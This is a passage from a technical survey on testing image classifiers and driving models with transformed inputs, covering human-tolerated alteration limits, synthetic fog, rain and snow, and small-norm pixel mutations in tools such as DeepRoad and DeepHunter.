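3. For each interval, use a one-sided binomial test to check whether people did significantly worse than on the originals.
4. Take the lowest Δv at which they did as the limit.

The binomial test asks how likely a given number of mistakes would be if the alteration made no difference. Suppose people get 95% of the originals right, and an interval contains 125 answers. We would expect about six mistakes. The chance of 11 or more is 4.9%, just under the usual 5% threshold, so 11 mistakes would count as a significant drop. Ten would not, because the chance of ten or more is 9.7%. (In their formal description, Hu and colleagues stop at the first interval with a probability of at least 0.05. For an ordinary binomial test this is the wrong way round, but their stated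 aim is to find where performance drops significantly.)

Human accuracy can drop without the drop being statistically significant. In the example, people could get only 92% of answers right and the interval would still be inside the human-tolerated range. With 25 answers instead of 125, it would take four mistakes to produce a significant result, so accuracy could fall to 88% without moving the limit. A smaller experiment therefore tends to give a more permissive limit, when a careful tester would want a stricter one. Smoothing reduces this problem, because it uses data from neighbouring intervals, but does not remove it. A safer rule would be to decide on the largest acceptable drop, say two percentage points, and keep only the intervals where the data rule out a larger one. A small experiment would then give a strict limit.

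Hu and colleagues estimate two limits for each transformation. The correctness limit, t_corr, is where people's accuracy drops. The prediction limit, t_pred, is where people's answers start to match the answers on the originals less well than they do for barely altered images. The table lists both limits for ImageNet and for the four transformations they tested on CIFAR-10.

| Transformation | ImageNet t_corr | ImageNet t_pred | CIFAR-10 t_corr | CIFAR-10 t_pred |
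|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Change in RGB values | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |

For brightness on ImageNet, the paper's text has 0.8 and 0.86 instead of the two values of 0.87. Testers who need numbers should use these lower values.

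The correctness limits on Δv range from 0.48 for colour jitter to 0.98 for defocus blur. They would be about the same for every transformation if Δv measured exactly what matters for recognition. So Δv makes different images comparable under one transformation, but a tester cannot use the limit for blur on colour changes. It is also unclear which limit should apply when a program blurs an image and then changes its colours.

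The value of 0.28 for contrast looks doubtful. It would mean that people's answers start to change long before their accuracy drops, which is possible if as many wrong answers become right as right ones become wrong. But on CIFAR-10 the limit for predictions (0.86) is higher than the limit for accuracy (0.63). The prediction limits are also less stable because the baseline for each comes from the 5% of pairs with the smallest Δv, which is only 50 photographs. And because nobody saw both versions of a photograph, the comparison is between answers from different people, who may disagree about a car for reasons unrelated to contrast.

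The correctness limits also help in judging ImageNet-C's severity levels, which were not checked with human participants. Hu and colleagues found that its brightness images exceed the range humans tolerate, while its images with Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost do not reach the limit of that range. Dropping the highest level from every corruption would therefore remove some images that people can still label, at least when the task is recognising cars.

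### Two requirements for the model

The correctness-preservation requirement is that the model must be at least as accurate on altered images inside the range as on the originals:

accuracy on follow-up images with Δv ≤ t_corr ≥ accuracy on source images

The prediction-preservation requirement needs no stored labels. It uses the share of images for which f(T_c(x)) = f(x), and compares the whole range with the least altered images, those with a Δv of at most some small ε:

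share unchanged for Δv ≤ t_pred ≥ share unchanged for Δv ≤ ε

Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with three photographs and six brightened or darkened versions. The classifier ResNet50 correctly classified one of the three originals and two of the six altered images. Its accuracy was 33% on both sets, so it met the first requirement. It failed the second because its output changed on one of the three more heavily altered images, though it stayed the same on the other five.

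Both requirements apply to averages, unlike the invariance relations in earlier sections, which apply to individual images. A model can change its output on a particular photograph and still meet both requirements if its results on other images offset the error.

To check a model, Hu and colleagues draw 200 batches of 50 photographs, alter them within the range, and calculate the model's accuracy for each batch. The reliability distance is the accuracy on the originals minus the accuracy on the altered images, so zero or less is good. For ResNet50 and Gaussian noise, the average distance was 0.0045, with a standard deviation of 0.0061. To be 95% confident that the true distance is not above zero, they require

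0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 ≤ 0

The left side is 0.0145, so ResNet50 did not pass. This means that Hu and colleagues have not shown that it satisfies the requirement, which is a weaker conclusion than theirs, that it does not. To show a violation with the same confidence, they would need 0.0045 − 1.645 × 0.0061 to be above zero, but it is −0.0055. These numbers are compatible with a model that is slightly worse or slightly better on noisy images.

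A model that met the requirement exactly would fail the check 95% of the time. ResNet50 labelled 99.53% of the originals correctly, and with a standard deviation of 0.0061 it would have needed an accuracy of about 100.5% on the noisy images to pass.

The standard deviation may also be the wrong number to use. According to the description of the method, it measures how much the results vary between batches of 50, which does not shrink when the tester adds batches. The average of 200 batches is much more certain than any single batch. If the batches are roughly independent, the standard error of that average is 0.0061/√200, or about 0.0004. A distance of 0.0045 would then be clear evidence of a violation, though a small one of less than half a percentage point.

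None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. This did not surprise them, because nobody had trained the models on images covering the human-tolerated range. The way the check works also made it unlikely that any model would pass. The distances are more informative. On ImageNet they were mostly below half a percentage point, and several models did slightly better than the prediction-preservation requirement. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of the RLAT model fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

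Models also rank differently on the two requirements. Under JPEG compression, one of the seven CIFAR-10 models had the second-best result for correctness and the worst for keeping its earlier outputs.

Hu and colleagues consider the objection that human performance may be too high a standard for these models. They keep this standard to make a fair comparison, and suggest that a model might meet it if trained on images from the whole range.

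### An average limit and a single image

A tester looking for individual failures would compute Δv for each follow-up image, discard those above the limit t_corr, and reuse the source label for the rest. But t_corr is the point where average performance drops, so the source label can already be wrong for some images below it.

In the earlier example, people classified 95% of the original images and 92% of the altered ones correctly, and the difference was not statistically significant. The extra mistakes might be spread evenly across the altered images, with about one more person in thirty misreading each one. Or they might all come from 3% of the images, in which nobody can see the car. In that case, if the model changes its output on 10 of every 100 images, including those three, then three of the ten reported failures are false positives.

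Some evidence suggests that people's mistakes concentrate on particular images. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) analysed people's answers on distorted photographs from an existing dataset. With moderate contrast loss, and with a filter that removes coarse shapes and leaves fine detail, accuracy fell while agreement between people on which images they got wrong rose slightly.

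With five answers per image, a tester could count the images in each interval that most participants got wrong. A limit based on that count would be more useful for finding individual failures than one based on the average.

The filter also misses small changes that alter the correct label. VIF adds up information from the whole image, so closing the lower curve of a 5 into a loop could give a low Δv even though people would now read a 6. If the program computes VIF from brightness alone, as is common, Δv will also be low when a red traffic light turns an equally bright green. The eight transformations in the experiment degrade the whole picture, and the limits are meant for changes of that kind.

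### Other tasks, datasets and transformations

People need very little visual information to answer "car" or "not car". The correctness limit of 0.98 for defocus blur means that they could still do so when, by VIF's estimate, only 2% of the visual information was left. A dark shape of the right proportions on a grey strip may be enough. The correctness limit would surely be lower if people had to tell a 30 speed sign from an 80 sign. The answers are no guide to steering either, because participants did not have to say where the road went.

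Hu and colleagues say they chose two classes and eight transformations to stay within their budget, and leave other tasks to future work. They also state that the human data are specific to a task, image type and transformation, so a tester should not apply the values for cars to road signs.

All four correctness limits are lower on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. For JPEG compression, the limit falls from 0.94 to 0.60. CIFAR-10 photographs are tiny and already look blurry. An original that is hard to recognise can take less further damage, but its Δv still starts at 0 because Δv measures only the change from the source image.

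Hu and colleagues checked whether the limits would hold for new photographs from the same dataset by repeating the estimate on two random subsets, each with 60% of the images. They found no significant difference from the full set. This is a weak test because each subset is part of the full set and the two subsets must share at least a third of their images. A better test would compare two groups of photographs with none in common.

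A tester with a new task or dataset therefore has to run a new experiment. Hu and colleagues estimate that this takes 1,000 seconds per transformation, based on 5,000 answers at 0.2 seconds each, but they count only the time the images are visible. A later experiment by the same group took about 5.55 hours for 2,000 images with five participants each, or two seconds per answer. At that rate, 5,000 answers take just under three hours of participants' time, still far less than labelling a training set.

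VIF does not work for rotation, shifts, zoom or mirroring because it compares the two images position by position. If a photograph shifts sideways by a few pixels, VIF counts most of the fine detail as damaged, although people can still recognise the object. Hu and colleagues therefore restrict Δv to changes such as noise, blur, brightness and contrast. Metrics based on neural networks may cover more kinds of change, but the group preferred VIF because its mathematical definition makes clear where it applies.

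For rotation, a tester can run the same experiment without Δv and sort the answers by angle. An angle has a more consistent meaning across images than an amount of added brightness. Each class still needs its own limit, and some originals are already tilted.

### Comparing models with people over the whole range

Five members of the group extended the experiment to 14 kinds of damage and 7,718 participants in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024). Participants chose among 16 classes instead of two. The researchers went beyond finding a limit by plotting accuracy against Δv from 0 to 1, once for people and once for the model. They call the area under each curve visually-continuous corruption robustness (VCR).

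If A_h is the area under the human curve and A_h>m is the area by which people are ahead of the model, then

HMRI = 1 − A_h>m / A_h

where HMRI stands for human-relative model robustness index. It equals 1 if the model does at least as well as people at every value of Δv. A second index measures how far the model is ahead of people, wherever it is. For an ordinary ResNet-50 and median blur, the model's area was 0.532 and it was never ahead. Its HMRI was 0.635, so the human area must have been about 0.84. After Shen and colleagues retrained the network on images from across the range, its HMRI rose to 0.828.

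The average includes Δv values up to 1, where nobody can recognise the images, and the model's score drops when it doesn't return the original label for them. The HMRI largely corrects for this by comparing the model with people, whose scores drop for the same reason. It is therefore a better figure to report than the raw area, which has no such correction.

The curves for people fall slowly at first, then much faster beyond a turning point. This supports the idea of a limit, although the turning point differs between kinds of damage. For noise it is about 0.8, while the limit for noise in the car experiment was 0.91. The two numbers were calculated differently, but we would expect the first to be lower if 16 classes are harder to tell apart than two.

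Shen and colleagues also found that the human curves for four kinds of noise were statistically indistinguishable, as were those for five kinds of blur, so a tester can measure people's performance on one kind and reuse it for the others in that group. To check whether two transformations are similar enough, they suggest showing people pairs of altered images and asking whether the same transformation produced both. The check takes about five minutes, and if the answers are no better than guessing, one experiment is enough for both transformations. The shortcut applies only to human performance, because most models performed better with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise.

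ImageNet-C covers the range of visual change (Δv) unevenly. For Gaussian noise, it has almost no images with Δv below 0.5, and for motion blur, its images fall in only a third of the 40 Δv intervals. A fixed set of parameter values can therefore miss failures at low strengths, where the original label is most likely to still be correct. When Shen and colleagues ranked models by visually-continuous corruption robustness (VCR) instead of by their ImageNet-C results, one pair of models swapped places.

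None of the 21 models matched human accuracy across the whole range of Gaussian noise, but the best three did better than people above a Δv of 0.85. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark with stronger distortions, suggests that the gap has since narrowed further. The best models matched or slightly outperformed people on images broken into mosaics or disturbed by glitches, and models were typically more accurate than people when something covered part of the object or the lighting changed.

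These results show that some images still contain enough evidence for a model to recognize the object after most people no longer can. A tester who discards every image altered beyond the range humans tolerate will therefore discard some real failures. To keep those images, the tester has to rely on the scene standard, which bases the label on what was in front of the camera, and accept that no one can confirm the label by looking at the altered image.

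### Detection, and a scale without an image metric

Limits for object detection are more complicated because people have to find an object as well as name it. Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, split the task in two. Participants first locate objects, and then classify objects whose location they are given. Precision, the share of detections that are correct, splits in the same way:

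precision of detection = precision of location × precision of classification, given the location

If a model does at least as well on altered images as on originals in both location and classification, the product cannot fall, so the model meets the requirement for detection as a whole. A model can also meet the overall requirement while getting worse at one part, because an improvement in the other can offset the loss. *DecompoVision* includes two person detectors with the same overall score of 0.39, but one was better at meeting the location requirement and the other at meeting the classification requirement.

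Each of the two parts has its own range that people tolerate, and the lower of the two limits applies to the whole task. According to *Reliability Requirements*, a supplement to the work, the limit for each part is the lower of two values, one from precision and one from recall, the share of real objects that people find. These detection limits are cautious, which suits a tester who wants to reuse old labels.

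Xu and colleagues do without a measure of image change altogether and grade each distortion by how much worse people do. They convert accuracy p to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and calculate

score = (mean logit on distorted images − mean logit on undistorted images) / standard deviation on undistorted images

If people typically get 95% of the undistorted images right and 80% of the distorted ones, the logits are 2.94 and 1.39. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the score is −3.1. Since the formula uses only people's answers, it works for any transformation, including the geometric ones that VIF cannot handle.

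The analysis covered 65 conditions, each a single distortion at a single strength, with 16 classes and four participants per condition. Accuracy was not significantly different from that on undistorted images in only seven conditions, and people did better than guessing in 54. In about 47 conditions, then, they recognised some images but fewer than without distortion. A tester who allowed no significant drop in accuracy could use only the seven. The other 47 or so contain many images with clear labels, but the score can't be used to identify them because it gives every image in a condition the same value.

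## Limiting synthetic fog, rain and snow

Fog hides distant objects before near ones, so fog that leaves the correct steering angle unchanged can still hide a pedestrian further along the road. The tester therefore has to set a separate fog limit for each model output, and sometimes for each object.

### The fog equation

Most programs that add fog to a photograph calculate every pixel from the same optical model:

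I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

J is the pixel's colour in the clear image, and I is its colour in the foggy one. The distance from the camera to the object shown in the pixel is d. A, the atmospheric light, is the colour of the fog, which programs usually estimate from the sky. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. The attenuation coefficient β determines how thick the fog is, so it is the transformation parameter.

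Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, used this model to create Foggy Cityscapes, a foggy version of a well-known set of street photographs. They explain how β relates to meteorological visibility, the greatest distance at which t is at least 0.05. Solving exp(−βd) = 0.05 for d gives

visibility = ln(20) / β ≈ 3 / β

Fog by definition cuts visibility to less than 1 km, so β must be at least 0.003 per metre.

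The value of t is also the fraction of contrast that remains in the fog. If two points at the same distance have values J₁ and J₂ in the clear image, the atmospheric light cancels and their difference in the fog is t(J₁ − J₂). With β = 0.02 per metre, visibility is about 150 metres. An object keeps exp(−2), or about 14%, of its contrast at 100 metres and about 5% at 150 metres. If a pedestrian's coat is 60 grey levels darker than the wall just behind it, the difference falls to about 8 levels at 100 metres and 3 at 150 metres. Beyond about 205 metres it is less than one level, and an ordinary image file may store the same value for the coat and the wall.

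If there is only fog behind the pedestrian, the remaining difference in brightness between the two is t(J − A), where t is the fog's transmission, J is the pedestrian's brightness without fog and A is the fog's brightness. A pale grey coat that nearly matches the fog therefore disappears in much thinner fog than a black coat at the same distance, so even a limit in metres does not work for every pedestrian.

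Sakaridis and colleagues caution that a constant A is generally valid only for daytime images. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) applies the same model to simulated drives, half of them at night, so the stated visibility is a less reliable guide to what a person could see in the night images.

### Steering, speed and a distant pedestrian

Suppose a tester adds fog with β = 0.02 to images recorded in clear weather from a car driving at 120 km/h on a motorway. Lane lines 50 metres ahead keep 37% of their contrast. If that is enough to steer by, the recorded steering angle is still correct, within the usual tolerance.

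The recorded speed is not. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², a car travelling at v metres per second needs

1.5v + v²/10

metres to stop. At 120 km/h that is 161 metres, which is further than the visibility. If a driver can rely on seeing obstacles only up to 100 metres away, the highest safe speed is 25 metres per second, or 90 km/h. The tester should keep the recorded angle but replace the recorded speed with an upper limit. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in DeepRoad by testing steering only.

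Rain and snow also reduce grip, so *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) leaves them out, although it otherwise assumes that changing the surroundings preserves the driving label. If snow reduced braking to 2 m/s², the car would have to stay below about 62 km/h to stop within the same 100 metres.

If a pedestrian stands on the road 250 metres ahead, they are still in the scene, but only 0.7% of the contrast remains. The expected output depends on whether the tester labels what is in the scene or only what is visible in the image.

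| Output | Scene standard | Visible-evidence standard |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, with the near lane lines visible | recorded angle | recorded angle |
| Pedestrian 50 metres away | detected | detected |
| Pedestrian 250 metres away | detected | no detection required |
| Speed | recorded speed, if the road is clear | low enough to stop within the distance people can see |

The scene standard works badly for speed, because a driver in fog cannot know that the road ahead is clear. The visible-evidence standard makes sense for speed, whichever standard the tester uses for objects. If a model detects the hidden pedestrian, the tester should not count that as an error, because the pedestrian is there.

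The scene standard is easier to defend for a car that also has radar, because the car can reasonably be expected to detect a vehicle that fog hides from its camera. Panwar and colleagues leave their radar data unchanged in fog because the radar's wavelength, about 4 mm, is far larger than a fog droplet.

### White overlays and wrong distances

A simpler program mixes the same amount of white into every pixel. Zhang and colleagues object that DeepTest's fog looks like a dimmed photograph mixed with smoke, and that real fog should get denser with depth. The table compares how much contrast remains in fog with β = 0.02 and under a uniform overlay that matches the fog at 50 metres.

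| Distance | Depth-based fog | Uniform overlay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 82% | 37% |
| 50 m | 37% | 37% |
| 100 m | 14% | 37% |
| 150 m | 5% | 37% |
| 250 m | 0.7% | 37% |

The overlay fades the nearby lane lines too much and the distant pedestrian too little. As the tester strengthens it, the steering label may become doubtful while distant objects are still visible, whereas in real fog the distant objects disappear first. Such an image therefore doesn't correspond to any visibility in metres.

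Depth-based fog has the same fault wherever the program has the wrong distance. A pedestrian 30 metres away should keep 55% of their contrast. If the program uses the distance of a building 150 metres away, only 5% remains and the label may no longer be valid. The distances supplied with the Cityscapes photographs contain large gaps and severe errors. Sakaridis and colleagues repaired these by fitting flat surfaces to small patches of similar colour. *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019) describes a later version of this repair that uses the outlines of labelled objects and generally keeps the edges between near and distant objects sharper.

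*Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) avoids these errors by adding fog to computer-generated scenes, whose distances are known. It also points out that depth files commonly store the distance from the image plane, which is shorter than the distance from the camera for objects towards the sides of the picture. At the edge of a camera view 100 degrees wide, an object with a stored depth of 50 metres is 78 metres away. In fog that leaves 37% of contrast at 50 metres, that object should keep 21%.

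Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, chose between two programs for estimating distance. One filled the gaps between laser measurements and put 97% of pixels within 25% of their true distance, but it placed parts of the sky only 40 to 50 metres away, which would have left them almost free of fog. The other used only the photograph and handled the sky properly, but it put just 81% of pixels that close to their true distance. They picked the photograph-only program because its fog was more consistent across the scene. The lost accuracy also matters to a tester, because at β = 0.02, an object 100 metres away that the program places at 125 metres keeps 8% of its contrast when it should keep 14%.

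### DeepRoad's rain and snow

Snow covers the road and the trees, so a program cannot imitate it just by fading what is already in the picture. Zhang and colleagues used UNIT, a network that learns to translate images of one kind into another. They trained it on sunny road images and on 1,000 frames each of heavy snow and hard rain, taken from YouTube videos. The sunny and snowy images showed different places.

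UNIT converts a sunny image into a list of numbers meant to describe its content whatever the weather. A generator trained on snow then turns those numbers into a snowy image. During training, UNIT must produce images that another network cannot tell from real ones, and must be able to translate them back into the originals. Neither requirement refers to lane lines, cars or steering angles. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that trees or cars may be missing from the results. A missing car can change the correct speed, and a redrawn road edge can change the correct steering angle.

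DeepRoad also has no equivalent of β, so a tester who doubts the label of a snowy image cannot reduce the snow and has to accept or reject the whole image. Zhang and colleagues published examples for readers to judge but reported no human check of the labels.

When a change in steering angle of more than 10 degrees counted as an inconsistency, snow produced 11,635 inconsistencies for the Autumn model, 4,839 for Chauffeur and 334 for Rwightman. In rain, Autumn had 5,279 inconsistencies whether the bound was 10, 20, 30 or 40 degrees. All of those changes were therefore larger than 40 degrees, which suggests that the model failed completely on these images.

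Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn does badly because it makes no use of earlier images. But Autumn starts by calculating optical flow, the apparent movement between frames, and DeepRoad translates each frame separately. If the rain texture changes at random between frames, the optical flow calculation may register the change as movement. The failures would then come from how DeepRoad makes its images. Running Autumn on real video of rain would help settle the question.

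A separate part of DeepRoad checks whether an image is similar enough to the training data for a driving model to use it. It extracts content and texture features from the image with VGGNet, an image classification network. It then reduces these features to three numbers, measures the distance to each of 600 training images, and averages the 100 smallest distances. If the average is above a threshold, it rejects the image. In an experiment on real images with a threshold of 2.5, it rejected all the rainy images, 85% of the snowy ones and 21% of the sunny ones. The experiment did not test the check on images generated by DeepRoad.

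A large distance means the model has had little training on such images, so a wrong output would not be surprising. It doesn't measure whether the correct output has changed. The check rejected most snowy images, even though a real snowy road has a correct steering angle. It might well accept a sunny picture from which a generator had removed one car, even if the removal changed the correct output. Adding snowy images to the training data would reduce the distances without changing any image's true label. A tester who used the check to filter DeepRoad's output would probably discard most of the rain and snow images.

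### Labels copied from clear images

Foggy Cityscapes comes in five densities, with visibilities of about 600, 300, 150, 100 and 50 metres. Sakaridis and colleagues chose several because real fog varies, and they copied the labels from the clear photographs. They were stricter about realism, keeping only the 550 of 3,475 finely labelled photographs that had an overcast sky and a usable estimate of the atmospheric light. They excluded sunny scenes because sharp shadows look wrong in fog.

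Later studies chose fog densities that overlap only partly. Mohamed and Huang used visibilities from 50 to 300 metres, reasoning that ordinary cameras can manage the mild haze above that range, and left the bounding boxes unchanged. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) uses 75, 50 and 30 metres to find where perception begins to degrade. Names such as "light fog" can't replace these figures because their meaning varies between papers. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) uses "light fog" for a β of 0.03, which corresponds to a visibility of about 100 metres if β is per metre. Panwar and colleagues call the same density moderate.

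In FogDrive, Panwar and colleagues label vehicles up to 100 metres away and use the same labels in clear weather and in every density of fog. In their densest fog, with a visibility of 50 metres, a vehicle at 100 metres keeps 0.25% of its contrast. Even a black car would differ from white fog by less than one grey level. Panwar and colleagues found that 95.1% of their boxes were correct, but they checked them against the simulator's record of the scene. The boxes are useful for testing a car with radar, but in a test of a camera-only detector, the most distant ones will produce failures that no such detector could avoid.

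Some datasets label hidden objects on purpose. *Fog-FWL* (2026) is a dataset for recovering objects that fog conceals from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. It first records each scene without fog, then labels the object's position in the foggy recording even if the object's reflection has left no detectable peak.

A method that keeps both kinds of label comes from Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021), in *ACDC*, a set of 4,006 real driving photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Annotators worked in two stages:

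1. They labelled the photograph on its own, leaving out any pixel whose class they could not be sure of.
2. They looked at the surrounding video and a clear-weather photograph of the same place, then filled in and corrected the labels.

Pixels whose label changed between the stages form a mask of regions that people could not identify reliably from the photograph alone. The final labels suit the scene standard, and removing the masked regions makes them suit the visible-evidence standard. Annotation took an average of 3.3 hours per image because annotators labelled every pixel.

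A tester with synthetic fog can do the same with less work for a few important objects, because the clear image shows exactly the same scene as the foggy one. Viewers must see the foggy image first, because anyone who has seen the clear one knows where to look.

DeepLabv3+, a segmentation model, scored 68.7% on the foggy photographs when every labelled pixel counted, and 73.1% when it received the correct mask and the scoring gave credit for treating the masked regions as uncertain. People were especially hard to segment in fog, with an IoU of 53.5%, compared with 70.8% in rain and 78.2% in snow. Sakaridis and colleagues attribute this to low contrast combined with the small size of distant people. Roads and pavements were harder to segment in snow, which makes them look alike.

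### Human judgements and real fog

In most studies that show people synthetic weather, participants judge how realistic it looks. Mohamed and Huang showed 22 people pairs of foggy images at the same visibility, one from their own program and one from an earlier dataset, Multifog KITTI. Participants found the fog from the new program more realistic in 93% of 440 comparisons. However, detectors trained on either kind of synthetic fog and then on real fog had statistically indistinguishable scores. The comparisons also don't show that the labels were right, because nobody had to find a car or a pedestrian.

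*AutoMT* (2025), which generates altered driving scenes from traffic rules, asked people to rate 118 of these scenes for consistency. They rated 64.5% above neutral but agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.27 (1 is perfect agreement). *DILLEMA* (2025) tested more directly whether images altered by a generative model still showed what they should. People classified 99.7% of the altered images correctly, but they considered only 82.7% valid among those that the model under test got wrong. The bad images were therefore concentrated among the reported failures.

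Evidence is mixed on whether training with synthetic fog helps in real fog. Sakaridis and colleagues found in 2017 that training on Foggy Cityscapes raised a segmentation model's score on 101 real foggy photographs from 44.3% to 49.7%. But on ACDC's foggy photographs, a model trained on Foggy Cityscapes scored 45.6%, slightly less than one trained only on clear-weather images, which scored 46.4%. Mohamed and Huang also found no benefit from synthetic fog alone. On 1,140 real foggy images, their detector scored 0.065 out of 1 after training on clear images and 0.063 or 0.059 after training on synthetic foggy ones. All three scores are so low that differences between the datasets, such as the country where the images were taken, may matter more than the fog.

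These were training experiments, so they do not directly show how many failures in synthetic fog would also occur in real fog, but they give a reason to confirm important failures on real images. Matching the fog density is difficult because real datasets usually do not record visibility.

### Limits from the approved operating conditions

A driving system does not have to work in every fog. Its developer specifies an operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is meant to operate, and an approval can be restricted to those conditions. The fog equation converts a visibility in the ODD into a limit on β. If the system may drive only when visibility is at least 100 metres, then

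β ≤ 3 / 100 = 0.03 per metre

Fog inside this limit can still hide distant objects, so the tester also needs a limit for each object. If people need a share m of the original contrast to recognise it, the label holds under the visible-evidence standard up to a distance of

d = ln(1/m) / β

With m = 10% and β = 0.03, this is 77 metres. The 10% is only an example, and the tester should measure m for the task with a recognition experiment. Objects beyond the resulting distance can stay in the image, but a failure to detect them should not count as an error.

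The same distance can also be used to check the ODD. With the reaction time and braking used earlier, a car can stop within 77 metres only at 76 km/h or less. If the ODD allowed 120 km/h in this fog, the car would need radar or another sensor to detect obstacles that the camera cannot show in time.

Outside the ODD, the expected output changes. At a visibility of 50 metres, this system should slow down, stop safely or hand over to a driver, so a correct steering angle is not enough to pass the test. DeepRoad's distance check is more suitable here because it is meant to recognise unfamiliar conditions, but with the threshold of 2.5, it would also reject about one in five sunny images.

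Synthetic rain and snow are harder to check against an ODD. A developer might limit rainfall to 10 mm per hour, but DeepRoad's network has no setting for rainfall, so a tester cannot tell which of its images are within that limit. The tester would instead need a simulation with a measured intensity or real recordings made alongside a rain gauge.

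## Limiting pixel mutations and small-norm changes

Some test input generators change individual pixels in whatever pattern is most likely to make the model fail. These changes can't be measured in physical units such as degrees of rotation or metres of visibility, so testers limit the total difference between the source and follow-up images instead. They assume that the label stays the same as long as this difference is small.

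### Measuring the distance between two images

Three measures are common, and all of them start from the difference at each pixel. Take a greyscale image with only four pixels:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source image | 0 | 100 | 200 | 50 |
| Follow-up image | 0 | 103 | 196 | 50 |
| Difference | 0 | 3 | −4 | 0 |

- The L0 distance is the number of pixels that changed, here 2.
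- The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, here √(3² + 4²) = 5.
- The L∞ (L-infinity) distance is the largest change to any one pixel, here 4.

Programs usually treat a colour pixel's red, green and blue values as three separate numbers. Researchers often rescale all values to between 0 and 1, which divides the L2 and L∞ distances by 255 and does not change L0.

Limiting one distance does not limit the others. Changing one pixel by 50 levels and changing 100 pixels by 5 levels each both give an L2 distance of 50, but the first change is a visible dot and the second is probably invisible.

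If ‖x′ − x‖ stands for whichever distance the tester has chosen and ε for the limit, the assumption is

if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then f*(x′) = f*(x)

The small-norm limit on pixel changes comes from research on adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered to make a model give a wrong output. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues explain in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) that researchers adopted the limit because a program can calculate the distance between two images but cannot determine the true label of the altered one.

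### DeepXplore and DLFuzz

DeepXplore, a tool from 2017, looks for images on which several models trained for the same task disagree. It calculates a gradient, which indicates for each pixel whether making it brighter or darker would increase the disagreement and activate neurons that earlier tests left inactive. Before changing the image, DeepXplore reshapes the gradient to fit one of three patterns:

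- Light adds the same amount to every pixel, or subtracts it.
- Occlusion changes only the pixels inside one small rectangle, which can be anywhere in the image.
- Blackout darkens several tiny patches, to imitate dirt on a lens.

These patterns restrict the form of the change more than its size. Changing the light alters every pixel, and occlusion can change the pixels in its rectangle by any amount. Neither ensures that the label stays correct, since extra light can erase a pale line on concrete and a small rectangle can cover a distant pedestrian. Blackout is particularly risky for MNIST because the background is already black, so darkening can only erase parts of the digit. A few patches over the left side of an 8 may leave a 3.

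DLFuzz (2018) needs only one model. It adds small changes to an image, calculated to activate more neurons, and keeps the altered image for further mutation if that image activates enough new neurons. It limits the L2 distance from the original to keep the changes invisible, so the model's output should stay the same. But a small L2 distance does not guarantee that a change is invisible. In Riccio and Tonella's study of five generators, automated validators accepted 84% of the generated images, but the images did not always keep their expected label.

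### DeepHunter's two limits

Xie, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *DeepHunter*, present a fuzzing tool, meaning one that runs a program on a long series of mutated inputs. It changes contrast, brightness, blur and noise, and it can also shift, scale, shear or rotate the image. Because it mutates its own output again and again, it needs a limit on the accumulated change. If N is the number of pixel values in the image, a mutated image x′ is acceptable when at least one of these conditions holds:

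L0(x, x′) < α · N

L∞(x, x′) < β · 255

A few pixels may change by any amount, or any number of pixels may change by a limited amount. The tool's published code sets α to 0.02 and β to 0.20. With these values, up to 15 of the 784 pixels in a 28 × 28 MNIST image can go from black to white, or all 784 can change by up to 50 levels.

Neither condition works for geometric changes. Suppose a digit has a white vertical stroke 2 pixels wide and 20 pixels tall, and the tool shifts it sideways by 2 pixels. Eighty pixels change by the full 255 levels, so the image fails both conditions, although people would still read the same digit. After a geometric change, DeepHunter measures later changes from the transformed image, so the shift does not count. It then allows no further geometric changes to that image. Xie, Chen and colleagues say in *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks* that,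 in their experience, repeated geometric changes tend to produce invalid images.

DeepHunter reports an error whenever the model was right about the source image and gives a different output for the mutated one. In an experiment with 500 MNIST images and 2,000 rounds of mutation, it reported 390 errors when it mutated at random and 2,096 when it favoured mutated images that activated new neurons. Both counts depend on the assumption that every mutated digit kept its label. One failed test on the project's website, *Examples of DeepHunter Fuzz Testing Results*, shows why this assumption needs checking. Over 14 steps, the tool surrounded a 3 with dots, which the website describes as resembling a dotted rectangle or a zero. People may well still read the image as a 3, but an output of 0 would be partly defensible.

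Xie, Ma and colleagues report a validity ratio of up to 98% for their mutated images. This is their best result, not an average, although they gave the figure without "up to" in the conference programme. The ratio refers to valid tests "with the same semantics as the original seed", which sounds like label preservation. They do not state in either version of the abstract who judged the images, whether the judges saw the originals, or whether the judges had to name the class or only confirm that the image was recognisable.

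Even if 98% of the images kept their labels, the other 2% could make up a much larger share of the reported errors, as with the rotated pictures of clothing.

### Small changes that turn one digit into another

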